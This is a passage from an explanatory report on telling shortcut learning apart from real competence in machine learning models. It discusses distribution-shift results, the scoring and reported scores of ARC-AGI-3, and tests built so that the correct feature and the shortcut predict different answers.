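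Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, models look for tumors in images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained when each design's results were averaged over ten training runs. The pattern also failed to hold when Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10 pictures. The altered-picture tests came later and are a more extreme exception, because all five models had perfect scores on the originals. On MATH-Perturb, by contrast, models that did better on the original problems usually did better on the hard versions too.

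Some of the strongest evidence of real competence on unfamiliar tasks comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes them as never-before-seen environments that test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out the goal. An agent has to discover the rules by acting, so it can't simply recall a solution.

The scoring also penalizes blundering into a solution. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, a level's score is the squared ratio of a human baseline's number of actions to the agent's:

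$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}}\right)^2$$

An agent scores 1% for a level if it needs 100 actions and the human baseline is 10. A low total can therefore mean that the agent finished few levels or finished them very inefficiently.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave 0.50% as the best score by a leading model when the test was released in March 2026. It also reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). An agent that completed every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline would score 62.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with different supporting software, which included context-management features designed by OpenAI, so that figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones.

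This rise is hard to explain as recall of particular answers, and it counts against any general claim that such models fail once a task is new. It is less clear how much of the rise reflects a general ability. The format had been public for months, and developers may have trained models on similar games, which would make new levels less unfamiliar. Success at new games also doesn't rule out shortcuts on familiar material. The test doesn't pair each game with a familiar one that would lead a model to a wrong answer, as a picture of a dog leads it to answer "four".

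### Tests with two predicted answers

On familiar inputs, the right feature and the shortcut give the same answer, so a high score there can't show which one a system uses. Researchers can learn more by changing the right feature, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and recording in advance what the system would do if it used the right feature and what it would do if it used the shortcut.

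| Test | Change | Right feature predicts | Shortcut predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve fitting | $x$ moves from 1 to 3 | 9 | 5 |
| CoinRun | The coin moves | The agent goes to the coin | The agent goes to the right end |
| Animal pictures | A dog gains a leg | "Five" | "Four" |
| Round table | The speaking order matters | 1/36 | 1/12 |

Researchers can tell a shortcut from plain inability by predicting which wrong answer the shortcut would produce. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, all but 0.4% of GPT-5's answers on altered counting pictures were either correct or the usual count, which is strong evidence for the shortcut. If its wrong answers had been scattered over many numbers, poor perception would have been the better explanation. On the hard versions of problems in MATH-Perturb, most of the errors that Huang and colleagues inspected did not come from using the original problem's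 method, so judging by the drop in accuracy alone would have overstated the role of memorization.

Controls rule out other explanations. The simple versions in MATH-Perturb show whether any edit at all lowers a model's accuracy, and the CoinRun baseline shows how often an agent would reach the coin by accident. Vo and colleagues' questions about unaltered pictures establish that the models recognize the objects, but not that they can count, since a model can answer from memory.

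The main limitation is that someone has to think of the shortcut first. Moving the coin showed that the agent was not pursuing it, but not whether the agent was running right or running to the wall, because both led to the same place. Telling those apart took a second change and a new pair of predictions. The predicted answers also have to differ clearly on the changed inputs. At $x = 1.2$, squaring the number and following the straight line give answers only 0.04 apart, so a small measurement error could hide the difference.
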